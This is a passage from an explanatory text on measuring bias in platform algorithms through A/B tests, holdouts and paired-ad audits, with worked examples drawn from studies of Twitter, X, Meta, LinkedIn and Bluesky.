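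The audit found no consistent pattern by race, but given the quality of the labels, this is weak evidence that none exists. If 72% of the labels in each category were correct, the measured difference would be only 44% of the true one. The researchers had hoped to run controlled experiments with invented profiles, but LinkedIn's spam detection and identity checks hindered them.

### The audit of 70 million feed events

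Outside researchers can avoid some of these problems if a platform lets them analyse its records. *OpenMined*, a case study on the British government's website, describes how four researchers did this at LinkedIn and the video site Dailymotion, in a project that ended in November 2023. They sent their code to the companies through the software PySyft and received only the results. OpenDP, which supplied the privacy software, says each row of LinkedIn's data recorded the top post in a member's feed during one session.

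The random noise in the answers had to provide differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can change the probability of a given answer. LinkedIn gave the researchers a privacy budget, usually written ε, and every question used up part of it. For a simple count to which each person contributes at most one, the noise typically has a standard deviation of √2/ε. If a total budget of 1 were split equally among 20 questions, the standard deviation for each count would be about 28. That is small compared with the 4,800 women who applied on the job site, but almost as large as the count for a cell with 33 members.

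The researchers first tested their code on mock data to avoid wasting the budget. According to *Private Map-Secure Reduce*, the real data had many more extreme values than the mock data, so analyses that had worked in testing failed, and the researchers had to revise them over several requests.

The main published result is that technology, finance and law had a share of posts two to three times their share of US employment. *Private Map-Secure Reduce* presents this as evidence that the method can uncover algorithmic bias. But office workers are more likely to use LinkedIn, so the same pattern could appear in a feed with no ranking. To isolate the algorithm's contribution, the researchers would have needed at least to compare the top posts with the other posts the feed could have shown.

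## Effects on other users and over longer periods

The experiments described so far assume no interference between users. Let z₁ to z_N record which version each of N users gets. User i's outcome could depend on every user's version, written Yᵢ(z₁, …, z_N), but the usual analysis assumes it depends only on i's own, written Yᵢ(zᵢ). This is part of the "stable unit treatment value assumption", or SUTVA. The assumption is reasonable when testing the colour of a button, but it fails when users compete for the same views or jobs, repost each other's messages, or supply the data that train a shared algorithm.

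### Authors who compete for the same views

Suppose two authors share 100 views equally. A platform tests a boost on one of them, who then gets 60 views while the other gets 40. The measured effect is 60 − 40 = 20 views. But if the platform boosts both authors, they go back to 50 each, so launching the boost doesn't change either author's views.

Competition can also make a remedy for inequality look more effective than it is. Suppose a platform divides 10,000 views among 100 women and 100 men in proportion to their ranking weights, which are 4 for each woman and 6 for each man. Each woman gets 40 views and each man gets 60. The platform then raises the weight to 6 for a random half of the women. Those women get 54.5 views each and the other women get 36.4, so the test shows a gain of about 18 views. If every woman had the higher weight, each would get 50 views, a gain of only 10. The test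 overstates the gain because the boosted women take some of their views from the other women.

Greenwood and Garg (2026), in *Paper Skygest*, mention an experiment of this kind by Qiu and colleagues. Influential economists on Twitter reposted a random selection of the papers that new economists use to apply for jobs. Women whose papers they promoted received 0.9 more job offers on average. The promotion would probably help less if every candidate got it, since departments have a limited number of positions to fill.

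### Effects on authors in a test on viewers

Platforms usually test a feed by randomly assigning viewers to different versions of it. Suppose a new ranking raises women authors' share of views from 40% to 50%. An analyst who compares male and female viewers will find no effect if both groups read as much as before. The change affects authors, and every author has viewers in both versions. If half of the viewers see each version, women authors get 45% of all views, and there is no control group of authors to compare them with.

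The analyst can find the change by grouping post views by the author's gender within each version, as LinkedIn could do to check Gallop's complaint. Because the platform assigned viewers at random, the difference between 40% and 50% is a valid estimate of how the ranking distributes attention among existing posts. The analyst has to treat each viewer as one unit when calculating the standard error, since the hundred posts one person sees are not independent.

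This count still excludes changes in how authors behave. If more attention encourages women to post more often, viewers in both versions see the extra posts, so comparing the versions does not reveal the increase.

### Clusters, separate markets and alternating periods

One remedy is to randomize clusters of connected users, so that most of a person's contacts get the same version. The price is precision. With m users per cluster and a correlation ρ between the outcomes of users in the same cluster, the variance rises by a factor of

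1 + (m − 1)ρ.

For 100,000 users in clusters of 100 and ρ = 0.05, the factor is 5.95, so the test is only as precise as one with about 16,800 independent users. *Choosing Online Experiment Designs under Interference in Ads, Recommendations, and Member-Experience Systems* (2026) likewise relates the smallest detectable effect to the test's duration and the effective number of assigned units, and warns against relying on the number of rows of data. The loss of precision can be greatest for small groups. People tend to connect with others like themselves, so most members of a minority might be in just 20 of the 1,000 clusters, and the estimate for that group would depend mainly on about ten clusters per version. Some connections also cross cluster boundaries, however the platform draws them.

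Another remedy is to randomize both sides of a market. The platform divides creators and viewers into separate treatment and control markets, and viewers see only creators from their own market. A boost for treated creators then cannot take views from creators in the control group. LinkedIn has used a related design that splits advertisers' budgets between the versions, and estimated from the resulting comparison that the bias from interference was up to 230% of the effect being measured.

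Isolating groups of users for a test can itself reduce the time they spend on content. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Isolation*, measured this effect at Snap with an A/A test. They kept 10% of viewers in a group and cut the share of creators those viewers could see from 70% to 10%. Time spent on exploration content, meaning new posts from creators the viewer isn't connected with, fell by 12.3%. In a smaller market, with 2% of viewers and 2% of creators, it fell by 29.8%. The effect on the whole feed was about a tenth as large, but tests on creators are usually meant to measure exploration.

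The explanation offered by Shen and colleagues is that a viewer sees the best matches available, and the best match in a small pool is usually worse. If exceptional matches are common enough (a "heavy tail"), keeping a share p of creators costs a fraction

1 − p^(1/α)

of match quality, where α is smaller the heavier the tail. With α = 10 and p = 10%, the loss is 21%, and it stays about 21% however large the platform grows. With a lighter, exponential tail, the loss does shrink, but slowly: from 24% with 10,000 candidate posts to 16% with a million.

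This loss affects both versions, so the comparison between them is still fair, but it describes a platform with fewer posts. Viewers with minority interests may be affected most. If only 30 creators post in someone's language, a market with 2% of creators has a 55% chance of containing none of them. With 300 such creators, the chance is 0.2%. A subgroup analysis could then find that a ranking has no effect for speakers of the rarer language only because their market contained no posts in that language.

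A platform can also switch everyone in a region back and forth between the two versions, which experimenters call a switchback design. All the people competing in that place at that time get the same version. Two weeks of daily switching in 20 cities produces 280 city-days, a small number compared with millions of users. The effects of each version also have to end quickly, so the design suits a change in delivery prices better than a change in a feed. Someone who follows a new account on Monday under one ranking will still see its posts on Tuesday under the other.

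Many teams randomize only one side of a two-sided platform and accept some bias in the estimated effect. The size and direction of that bias depend on the balance between supply and demand. *One-Sided Randomization in Two-Sided Platform Experiments* (2026) addresses which side to randomize.

### Twitter's ranked and chronological timelines

The best-known study of how a ranking treats groups of authors used a test on viewers. When Twitter introduced its personalized timeline in 2016, it kept a random 1% of accounts on the old one, which showed posts from the accounts a user followed, newest first. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) compared this holdout of nearly 2 million daily active accounts with a random 4% of accounts that got the personalized timeline. Twitter randomly assigned new accounts to one of the two groups on the day they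 were created.

For any set of posts, the researchers calculated

amplification = (share of treatment users reached)/(share of control users reached) − 1.

Zero means the posts reached the same share of users in both groups, and 100% means they reached twice the share on ranked timelines. The posts came from 3,634 accounts belonging to national legislators in seven countries, between April and August 2020. In six of the seven, Twitter's ranking amplified the main right-wing party more than the main left-wing one. The difference in Germany was not significant. The two largest differences were these:

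| Country | Left-wing party | Right-wing party | Right's reach relative to left's, compared with the chronological timeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Liberals, 43% | Conservatives, 167% | 2.67/1.43 = 1.87 times |
| United Kingdom | Labour, 112% | Conservatives, 176% | 2.76/2.12 = 1.30 times |

The last column is the interaction on a relative scale. Both parties in each country gained reach, so it is true that the ranking "amplified Labour", but that is little evidence of whether it treated the parties equally.

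When the researchers compared individual politicians, they found no significant association between a politician's party and the amplification of that politician's posts. This is compatible with the difference between parties, because a party's reach counts each person once, even if they see several of its politicians. Suppose each party has two politicians, and each politician reaches 100 people on chronological timelines and 200 on ranked ones. On chronological timelines, nobody sees both politicians from the same party, so each party reaches 200 people. If the ranking shows one party's politicians to separate audiences, that party's reach rises to 400. If it shows the other party's politicians to the same 200 people, that party's reach stays at 200, even though each of its politicians has doubled their audience. Anyone auditing women's reach would face the same choice between counting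 the people who see a post by any woman and measuring each woman's reach separately.

The researchers also found that far-left and far-right parties generally got less amplification than moderate ones. Their results for news depended on who classified the outlets. With ratings from the company AllSides, the ranking favoured partisan sources over centrist ones and the right slightly over the left. With ratings from Ad Fontes, another company, amplification was low for the partisan left (10.5%) and differed little among most other categories.

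Huszár and colleagues state that the experiment violates the no-interference assumption. Users with ranked timelines repost what they see, and those reposts appear on chronological timelines. The researchers expect this to shrink the differences between the groups, so the study probably understates the effects of personalization. That is plausible for each party separately, but reposts could still distort the comparison between parties. For example, the ranking might raise both parties' reach from 100 to 250 people, an amplification of 150%. If reposts also carry the left's posts to 50 more people in the control group, but none of the right's, the left's measured amplification is 250/150 − 1 = 67%, while the right's remains 150%. The ranking would then seem to favour the right, although the difference came from reposting.

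The treatment changed over the four years, partly because Twitter used this experiment to improve its ranking. People in the control group still got algorithmic recommendations in search and notifications, and people in the treatment group could switch to the latest posts. The study does not explain why the parties fared differently. Parties use Twitter in different ways, and a model that predicts likes and replies may have ranked one style of posting higher.

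The same comparison can show whether a ranking algorithm favours certain kinds of posts. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* compared Twitter's engagement-based ranking with a chronological baseline and found that the posts selected by the engagement-based ranking expressed 0.24 standard deviations more hostility towards political opponents.

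### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Twitter's control group had never had a personalized timeline. Most later experiments took the algorithm away from people who were used to it, and this difference affects the results. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid US users of X (formerly Twitter) to stay on a randomly chosen setting, algorithmic or chronological, for about seven weeks in 2023. About a quarter of the 4,965 who finished had been using the chronological feed beforehand. The experiment tested the effect of switching the algorithm on for these users and switching it off for the rest.

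| Effect, in standard deviations | Switching on | Switching off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 (p = 0.014) | −0.06 (p = 0.08) |
| Conservative views on policy and current events | +0.12 (p = 0.004) | +0.02 (p = 0.45) |
| Following conservative accounts | +0.17 (p = 0.015) | +0.01 (p = 0.85) |

If the algorithm had affected the views of both groups equally, switching it off would have had an effect of −0.12. By a rough calculation from the published p-values, the two groups' effects differ by 0.14 with a standard error of 0.05, or 2.9 standard errors. The asymmetry is therefore probably real, but its cause is less certain. People had chosen their original setting, and those who choose a chronological feed may be easier to influence in some way the survey did not measure.

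Gauthier and colleagues favour another explanation, which is that the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, and those who later switched it off kept following them. A platform that checks its ranking for bias by turning it off for existing users can run into the same problem. If the ranking has steered viewers towards men's accounts for years, a chronological feed will be full of men's posts too, and the test will show little difference.

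The study also directly measured how the feed setting affected whose posts were shown. A browser extension recorded the first 100 posts that some participants would see under each setting, so the researchers could compare the two feeds for the same person. News organizations wrote 26.7% of the posts in the chronological feed and 11.3% in the algorithmic one. Among viewers, the change in attitudes seemed to come from Republicans and independents, but the researchers caution that their sample was too small to test such differences reliably.

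Other researchers have replaced X's ranking with their own. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) used a browser extension to move hostile political posts up or down for about a week. Showing fewer of them warmed people's feelings towards the opposing party by about 2.1 degrees on a 100-degree scale. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months. Across 9,386 people, the gap between feelings towards their own party and the opposing party narrowed by about 1.5 degrees.

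Participants in a study like this are so few among a platform's users that they hardly affect each other, and creators have no reason to change what they post. Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if a platform adopted such a ranking for everyone, partly because creators would adapt to it. This guess is reasonable, but their experiment cannot test it.

### The control group in Meta's 2020 election experiments

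During the 2020 US election, Meta worked with academics on a series of experiments on Facebook and Instagram. In one, Guess and colleagues gave a random group of Facebook users a chronological feed from September 24 to December 23 and left the control group on the ordinary algorithm. They detected no effect on polarization. The share of content from untrustworthy sources was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one.

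Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, object that Meta was not using its ordinary algorithm. It made 63 emergency changes around the election, some of them meant to show people less news from unreliable sources. Using a separate set of Meta's data, they estimate that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by around 24% from November 3. They conclude that a considerable part of the 40.9% may be due to these temporary measures.

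If the measures cut the share of untrustworthy content in the algorithmic feed by 24% for the last 51 of the experiment's 91 days and did not affect the chronological feed, a rough calculation suggests that without them the algorithmic feed would have had about 32% less untrustworthy content than the chronological one. If the measures had been in effect for all 91 days, the estimated difference without them would be 22%. On these assumptions, the algorithmic feed would still have had less untrustworthy content, but the size of the difference depends on a change that readers of the original paper did not know about. Bagchi and colleagues acknowledge that their data define untrustworthy sources differently, that the dates don't match exactly, and that the public doesn't know when most of the measures began or what each one did.

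The experiment still compares the two feeds fairly as they were in those weeks, because the emergency measures do not undo the randomization. But it cannot support a claim about Facebook's algorithm in normal times. Reporting the results separately for the weeks before and after November 3 would help show how much the measures mattered.

The argument has since widened to include Meta's influence over the research. *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer* objects that none of the original publications explicitly mentioned the emergency measures. In *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work*, González-Bailón and Lazer (2025), who took part in the project, agree that companies have too much power over access to data but strongly reject the accusation that the academics let Meta control how they coded their variables. Their response addresses the academics' independence but does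 not resolve the question of the changing control feed.

The same difficulty affects a newer result from the project. Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues (2026), in *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020*, reduced consenting users' exposure to untrustworthy sources by about 70% and found no measurable effect on attitudes or beliefs, even among those who had seen the most. In UTS's *metabacked research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026), the researcher Marian-Andrei Rizoiu points out that Meta had already applied its emergency clean-up to the control group's feed. The experiment removed only about three of the 250 posts a Facebook user saw each day. Also, 23% of Facebook accounts received nearly 80% of the untrustworthy content, so an average over all users mostly describes people who saw little of it.

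### Novelty, habit and retrained models

Even with a stable control group, an effect can change during the test. People click on a new feature because it is new (a novelty effect), or avoid it until they have learned to use it. Stray and colleagues cite evidence that users take about three months to adjust to changes on a platform, much longer than a typical two-week test.

A short test can create false differences between subgroups that visit at different rates. Suppose everyone explores a new feature for their first ten visits and then ignores it. Daily visitors stop after ten days, but weekly visitors are still exploring when a two-week test ends, and will be for two more months. The analyst sees a larger benefit for weekly visitors than for daily visitors, although neither group benefits in the long run. Plotting the effect by day since first exposure, separately for people who visited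 often and rarely before the test, would show the effect fading for daily visitors.

Algorithms also adapt to interventions. Luo (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a short-video platform that promoted "sleep reminder" content to reduce late-night use. Late-night engagement instead rose by 14.75%, and the increase lasted for weeks after the campaign ended. By Luo's account, the campaign revealed a demand for this content that the recommendation system had not detected. The system learned from the new data and kept recommending more of what held people's attention.

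In an A/B test, both versions often learn from the same data, which can distort the comparison between them. Some researchers call this error symbiosis bias. Suppose the job site's old ranking rarely shows vacancies written in Spanish and so has little data on who would apply for them. The new ranking shows them to the treatment group, which generates the missing data. If both models retrain on everyone's clicks, the old ranking improves as well, and the test no longer shows the new one's advantage for Spanish speakers. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) examines when a test can still identify the better algorithm despite shared data.

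Shared training data can also hide a growing harm. Suppose a new ranking, retrained on its own results, cuts women authors' share of views by 2% each month. A year after a full launch, a 40% share would have fallen to 31%. In a test on 5% of viewers, the old ranking still generates 95% of the training data, so the decline would barely begin. Training each version only on its own data avoids this mixing, but leaves the new version with far less data to learn from, especially about small groups.

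### People who left before the test

An A/B test includes only people who still use the product. If the current version has already driven some users away, neither the baseline gap nor the subgroup effect will reflect what happened to them.

In a hypothetical case, 10,000 blind people join the job site, and 7,000 leave because its vacancy pages do not work with screen readers. The other 3,000 find ways around the problem and apply as often as sighted members, at 12%, so the control group shows no baseline gap. When the site tests a repaired page, the 3,000 still apply at about 12%, and the repair seems to have no effect. A team that relied on these results would abandon the repair, even though the 7,000 who left needed it.

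The site can look for members who left in two ways. It can send a random half of its former members a message about the repaired page and compare how many in each half come back and apply. It can also assign new members to a version when they join and count everyone it assigned, recording zero applications for those who leave. The second approach is possible when a site assigns accounts at creation, as Twitter does. Neither approach reaches people who heard that the site was unusable and never joined.

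### What a long holdout can measure

A holdout lets novelty wear off and measures the combined effect of changes whose individual effects are too small to detect. Suppose the job site makes 100 changes in a year, and each lowers women's application rate by 0.02 percentage points. In the test described earlier, the standard error for women was 0.23 points, so no single change would stand out from the noise. Together, the changes lower the rate by 2 points. If the site has 200,000 women and keeps 2% of them off all the changes, the 4,000 women in the holdout give a standard error of about 0.52 points, which puts the 2-point drop 3.9 standard errors from zero. LinkedIn's 2021 holdout revealed a widening gender gap in this way.

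By the same arithmetic, a holdout can detect only large losses in small groups. A group of 2,000 members would have 40 people in the holdout, and the smallest loss the site could reliably detect would be about 14 percentage points, more than the group's entire application rate. Enlarging the holdout helps, but it withholds improvements from more people. The comparison also covers all the changes at once, so finding the harmful one takes further tests.

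A longer test does not remove interference either. People in a holdout read posts by authors who have adapted to the new ranking, and compete for jobs with members who have the new features. The longer the holdout runs, the more the platform around it changes. Twitter's control group in 2020 therefore does not show what Twitter would have been like without personalization. Twitter did not train its ranking models on the control group's data, but it evaluated the models on those users and considered the results when deciding which features to launch.

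### Experiments by outsiders on Bluesky

Only a platform can run a holdout on its own algorithm, and few let outsiders take part. On Bluesky, anyone can build a feed that other people use inside the ordinary app. When someone opens such a feed, Bluesky sends the user's identifier to the feed owner's server, which returns a ranked list of posts. The owner can therefore randomly assign users to different rankings. According to *Whose Posts Get Ranked*, there are roughly 40,000 of these feeds by 18,000 creators.

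Greenwood and Garg run a feed called Paper Skygest, which shows people posts about research papers from accounts they follow. It has over 1,000 daily users, none of them paid. In November 2025, a random subset of users began receiving a version that also includes reposts and quotations. For each user, the system stores the first 30 posts from each ranking, including the ranking the user did not see.

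Those stored lists would make it easy to study authors. A researcher could compare how many of the top posts in each ranking were written by women, for the same reader at the same moment. A post's position also matters, since users were four times as likely to like a post at the top of the feed as one that never got above fifth place, though nobody had randomized the order.

Effects on readers take more data to detect. Suppose a researcher tests whether a new ranking changes the share of women among the authors people choose to read, and this share has a standard deviation of 15 percentage points across readers. With 500 readers per version, the test has 80% power to detect a change of 2.7 points. Within a group that makes up 5% of readers, the change would have to be at least about 12 points to be detected with the same power.

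*Open Platform Field Experiments* (Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues, 2026) explains how outside researchers can go beyond changing the ranking of posts on Bluesky by modifying the app itself or running a labelling service that attaches warnings to posts. These studies must follow Bluesky's published rules but need no further permission. They require programmers, servers and people willing to switch to the modified version, and these volunteers may differ from other users.

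Interference is still a problem because participants share a network with everyone else. In an example by Condom-Tibau and colleagues, an app that tests warnings about misinformation only simulates reposts of flagged posts and hides participants' new posts from people outside the study. This protects people who never agreed to take part and stops the treatment from spreading. But participants are then posting to almost nobody, and they could behave differently if they notice that the replies have stopped.

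## Advertising tests, where the algorithm chooses who sees each version

On the job site, every member who opened the jobs page saw the ranking the hash had assigned to them. An advertiser can also randomly assign people to one of two ads, but most will never see either ad, because the platform's algorithm chooses who does. This undermines an ordinary comparison of the two ads, but it also lets outside researchers study the algorithm, since anyone can buy ads and record who receives them.

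### How an ad reaches a person

The advertiser writes the ad, chooses an audience by traits such as age and location, sets a budget and picks an objective, such as clicks or sales. Each time the platform has room to show someone an ad, it holds an auction among the ads aimed at that person. On Meta's platforms, which include Facebook and Instagram, the highest bid does not always win. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula:

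total value = bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score.

The estimated action rate is the platform's prediction of how likely a person is to do what the advertiser wants. Suppose the job site bids $10 for a click and a shoe shop bids $20. The platform predicts a 2% chance that a certain woman will click on the job ad and a 0.5% chance that she will click on the shoe ad. If both ads have a quality score of 0.05, the job ad is worth 10 × 0.02 + 0.05 = 0.25 and the shoe ad 20 × 0.005 + 0.05 = 0.15, so she sees the job ad. Her neighbour, whom the platform expects to prefer shoes, sees the shoe ad. In practice, most advertisers set only a budget, and Meta chooses the bids.

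### What an advertiser's A/B test randomizes

When an advertiser tests two ads, the platform randomly divides the audience into two cells, one that can see only ad A and one that can see only ad B. If ad A wins an auction for someone in B's cell, Meta withholds it and shows the next best ad. Which ad a person is eligible to see is therefore random, but whether they see it depends on the auction.

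Suppose the job site tests two ads that are equally good. Some people click on 4% of job ads and everyone else clicks on 1%, whichever of the two ads they see. But the photo in ad A resembles earlier ads that frequent clickers liked, so the platform shows it mostly to them:

| People who saw the ad | Clicks on ad A | Clicks on ad B |
|---|---|---|
| Likely clickers | 320 of 8,000 (4%) | 120 of 3,000 (4%) |
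| Others | 20 of 2,000 (1%) | 70 of 7,000 (1%) |
| All | 340 of 10,000 (3.4%) | 190 of 10,000 (1.9%) |

Ad A appears to be 79% better. A check for sample ratio mismatch doesn't detect the problem, because each ad reached 10,000 people. Ad B could be the better ad and still get fewer clicks. If its click rates were 5% and 1.2% in the two groups, its overall rate would be only 2.3%. This is Simpson's paradox again, but here the advertiser can't fix it by analysing the groups separately, because the platform doesn't reveal who the likely clickers are.

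The platform shows each version of an ad to a different mix of people, which marketing researchers call divergent delivery. Splitting the results by gender doesn't solve the problem, because the women who saw ad A may still differ from the women who saw ad B in anything else the algorithm considers. An employer therefore can't use such a test to find out whether an ad's wording puts women off.

### Fourteen ads for the City of Detroit

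Braun and Schwartz (2024), in *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong*, encountered divergent delivery in 2018 while helping the City of Detroit recruit staff. They tested 14 ads on Facebook and Instagram users aged 18 to 40 who lived within 20 miles of City Hall. Twelve ads were for city jobs and combined three careers with two headlines and two styles of text. The other two promoted local non-profit organizations. In three weeks the ads reached 96,150 people, of whom 50.2% were women, but the share varied:

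| Ad | Women among the people reached |
|---|---|
| Domestic violence officer | 52.2% |
| Data analyst | 49.7% |
| Patrol officer | 47.4% |
| Non-profit campaign against truancy | 57.0% |
| Non-profit police athletic league | 50.8% |

All the ads had the same target audience, so these differences arose in delivery. The differences between the three careers are far too large to be due to chance (χ² = 137), but on their own they would barely distort a comparison of the ads. Even if women were twice as likely as men to respond, an audience with 52.2% women would respond only about 3% more often than one with 47.4%.

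The more serious concern is that the algorithm also selects people by characteristics Facebook does not report, such as their past behaviour, which may predict their response much better than gender does. Braun and Schwartz therefore doubt that reweighting the results by gender would fix the comparison.

For each ad, the test included a holdout group of people whom the algorithm had selected for the ad but who did not see it. Comparing an ad with its own holdout gives a fair estimate of its effect, but comparing the effects of two ads is not a fair test between them, because each effect applies to a different mix of people.

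### Lift tests and A/B tests at Meta

Meta's Lift tests compare showing people an ad with not showing it. Meta randomly divides the audience into a test group and a control group, and runs the same auctions for both. When the ad wins an auction for someone in the control group, Meta removes it just before display and shows the runner-up. The algorithm therefore selects people the same way in both groups. An analyst with the necessary data could split the results by gender, because the women in the two groups are comparable.

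An A/B test on Meta has no group from which the ad is withheld. It compares the outcomes that Meta attributes to each campaign, and the algorithm can show each one to a different audience. *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments*, a 2025 study by Gordon Burtch and colleagues, checked both tools for imbalance by comparing users on 86 characteristics, including gender, age and phone type. Of these, 72 were numbers that Meta uses to summarize a person's behaviour when it ranks ads.

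| | Lift tests | A/B tests |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tests | 3,204 | 181,890 |
| Differences significant at the 5% level | 5% | 25% |
| Differences larger than 0.2 standard deviations | 0.16% | 22% |

The 5% in the Lift tests is what chance alone would produce. Small tests can produce large random differences, so chance may account for some of the 22% in the A/B tests, but it can't explain why a quarter of the differences were significant. The threshold of 0.2 standard deviations is also fairly lenient, since for gender it is about 10 percentage points, twice the difference between Detroit's patrol officer and domestic violence officer ads.

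Many of these A/B tests compared campaigns with different audiences or budgets, which would reach different people anyway. Among 46,912 tests in which the two campaigns had the same settings, the imbalance was smaller but persisted. When the objective was a conversion, such as a purchase, 32% of the differences were significant, compared with 18% in the 612 tests where the objective was awareness, which means showing the ad to as many people as possible.

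Burtch and colleagues then looked for awareness tests with one still image per ad and almost no repeat views. They found three, and later 17 more from a two-year period, and could not detect imbalance in either set. An earlier test by Burtch and another researcher, which showed five ads only in the Facebook news feed, also looked balanced. However, they checked only 1% of its 1.8 million impressions, about 3,600 per ad, and a sample that small could easily miss a gender difference of two percentage points.

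They advise advertisers who want to isolate an ad's content to aim for reach, keep all settings identical and choose placements by hand. Meta has since made the last step harder. *Meta removes option to exclude ad placements* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported in August that brands would no longer be able to decide which apps show their ads. *Meta Removes Placement Exclusions* (Nirav R., 2026) says the change affects campaigns for sales, leads, app promotion and engagement. That list does not include awareness campaigns, so the most balanced design may still be available.

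Burtch works part-time for Meta, and three of his four co-authors are regular employees who own its stock. These ties matter most for the reassuring results, such as the balance in Lift tests, although the design of a Lift test is a good independent reason to expect balance. Outsiders also cannot check the 72 behavioural measures, because Meta reports only age and gender to advertisers.

The study also describes Meta's view that divergent delivery is intended and informative, because an advertiser who plans to run the winning ad on Meta wants to know how it will perform with the algorithm's help. In the example above, ad A would probably get more clicks next month. But Detroit also wanted to use its results for posters and job fairs, where no algorithm selects people who are likely to click, so the test could give the wrong answer there.

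Researchers have often missed this distinction. Boegershausen, Cornil and colleagues (2025), in *On the persistent mischaracterization of Google and Facebook A/B tests*, reviewed 133 published studies that used such tools. Researchers had wrongly presented most of these studies as randomized experiments and had reported most findings as causal effects. The problem had not become much less common over time.

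### Paired ads, where uneven delivery is the finding

For someone studying access to jobs, the audience is the result. Detroit's ads for patrol officers reached proportionally fewer women than its ads for domestic violence officers, although the city had asked for the same audience. A marketing researcher has to treat that as a flaw in the experiment, but an auditor can set up an experiment to measure it:

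1. Choose two ads for comparable opportunities that have historically attracted different groups, such as two colleges with similar admission standards but different student bodies.
2. Build one audience from people whose race or gender appears in public records, such as voter files.
3. Run both ads at the same time, with the same audience, budget and objective.
4. Count how many people from each group each ad reaches.
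5. Compare the group's share of the two ads' recipients.

Auditors call this the paired-ad method. Unlike a blindness test, it varies the ad and leaves the people as they are. If a group makes up shares s₁ and s₂ of the n₁ and n₂ people the ads reached, and s of both sets combined, the test statistic is

Z = (s₁ − s₂)/√(s(1 − s)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)).

With shares of 52% and 44% and 1,500 recipients for each ad, Z is 0.08/0.018 ≈ 4.4, far more than chance would produce.

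Auditors compare a pair of ads because a single ad would not show whether the platform had skewed its audience. If 60% of one ad's recipients were Black, the reason might be that fewer white users were online that day, or that other advertisers were bidding more for them. Auditors reason that such conditions affect both ads equally, so they attribute any difference between the two audiences to the platform.

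Ali, Korolova and colleagues developed the method on Facebook in *Discrimination through optimization* (2019), spending just over $8,500. The US Department of Housing and Urban Development had recently accused Facebook of discriminatory advertising, and the company had replied that there was "no evidence" that its delivery system played a part. Ali and colleagues found large differences in who saw ads with identical targeting. In the most extreme cases, the audience was 90% male and 72% white for ads for lumber jobs, 85% female for supermarket cashier jobs, and 75% Black for taxi jobs.

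They also tested whether viewers' reactions caused the differences. They took pictures that would stereotypically interest men or women and made them more than 98% transparent, so that people saw a blank white square but software could read the image. The ads still reached significantly different audiences depending on the hidden picture. Viewers could not have reacted to a picture they couldn't see, so Facebook was probably classifying the images automatically and choosing the audience accordingly.

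### Whether pairing rules out other explanations

In their 2025 study of inferred race, Imana and colleagues call paired ads the only known way to separate the algorithm's role from market forces and differences in who is online. Because both ads run at the same time, the method accounts well for who is online, but it accounts less well for market forces.

Ali and colleagues showed how strong those forces can be by running identical ads on daily budgets from $1 to $50. The audience was more than 55% male at very low budgets and less than 45% male at high ones, probably because women cost more to reach, so an ad that can't compete on price goes mostly to men. Giving both ads the same budget may not remove this effect, because an ad with a low predicted response or quality score also competes poorly.

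Suppose the platform predicts the same response from men and women, but values ad A at 0.20 for everyone and ad B at 0.10. Other advertisers compete harder for women. With equal numbers of auctions for men and women, the results might be:

| | Auctions won for men | Auctions won for women | Women's share of the audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ad A | 90% | 80% | 47% |
| Ad B | 60% | 30% | 33% |

The audiences differ by 14 percentage points, although neither prediction depends on gender. Automatic bidding may offset part of this difference by raising the weaker ad's bid until it spends its budget, but outsiders cannot see the bids. An auditor could run both ads at several budgets. If the difference persists even when the weaker ad has a much larger budget, its competitive position is unlikely to be the cause.

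The method also can't show whether the platform's predictions are wrong. *Into the Unknown* (Corpus and Koenecke, 2026) lists three main causes of skewed delivery: predicted relevance, competition for certain users, and real differences in how often groups respond to ads. A paired-ad audit measures their combined effect. It also misses any bias that affects both ads equally. If a platform showed every college ad to too few Black users, the two audiences would look the same. The audit does rule out the advertiser's targeting as the cause of the difference, because both ads had the same targeting.

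### The 2024 audit of education ads

*Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2024) paired three for-profit colleges with three public ones. Black students make up 25% of students at American for-profit colleges and 14% at public ones. Earlier research had linked for-profit colleges to lower earnings and more loan defaults. All six colleges accepted about half or more of their applicants and offered online degrees, which limited the influence of grades and distance.

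The neutral version of each ad showed a campus or logo and no people, and the headlines were the same apart from the college's name. Each ad ran for 24 hours on a budget of $50. The audience was 15,000 Black and 15,000 white voters from North Carolina. Meta reports where an ad's recipients are but not their race, so the researchers took the Black voters from one set of areas and the white voters from another. They then repeated each test with the areas swapped to make sure location did not explain the result.

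In all six tests, the for-profit college's ad reached an audience with a higher share of Black users than the public college's ad did, and in five the difference was statistically significant. The researchers then used ads from the colleges' own campaigns, with a Black face for each for-profit college and a white face for each public one. The differences grew, in one case from 7 to 11 percentage points. The researchers also tested three private universities that had faced legal scrutiny over their marketing or recruitment. DeVry University's ad reached an audience that was 52% Black, compared with 44% for Colorado State's.

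The consistent direction makes chance an unlikely explanation, although the six neutral tests involve only three pairs of colleges. Black users may also be more familiar with these for-profit colleges or know more people who studied there, and Imana and colleagues acknowledge that they could limit such factors but not eliminate them. They nevertheless conclude that Meta's platform discriminates by race. They rely on the legal doctrine of disparate impact, under which a sufficiently unequal outcome shifts the burden to the platform to explain and justify it. The audit can meet that standard without identifying the mechanism, although fixing the problem would require knowing it.

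### The settlement and the Variance Reduction System

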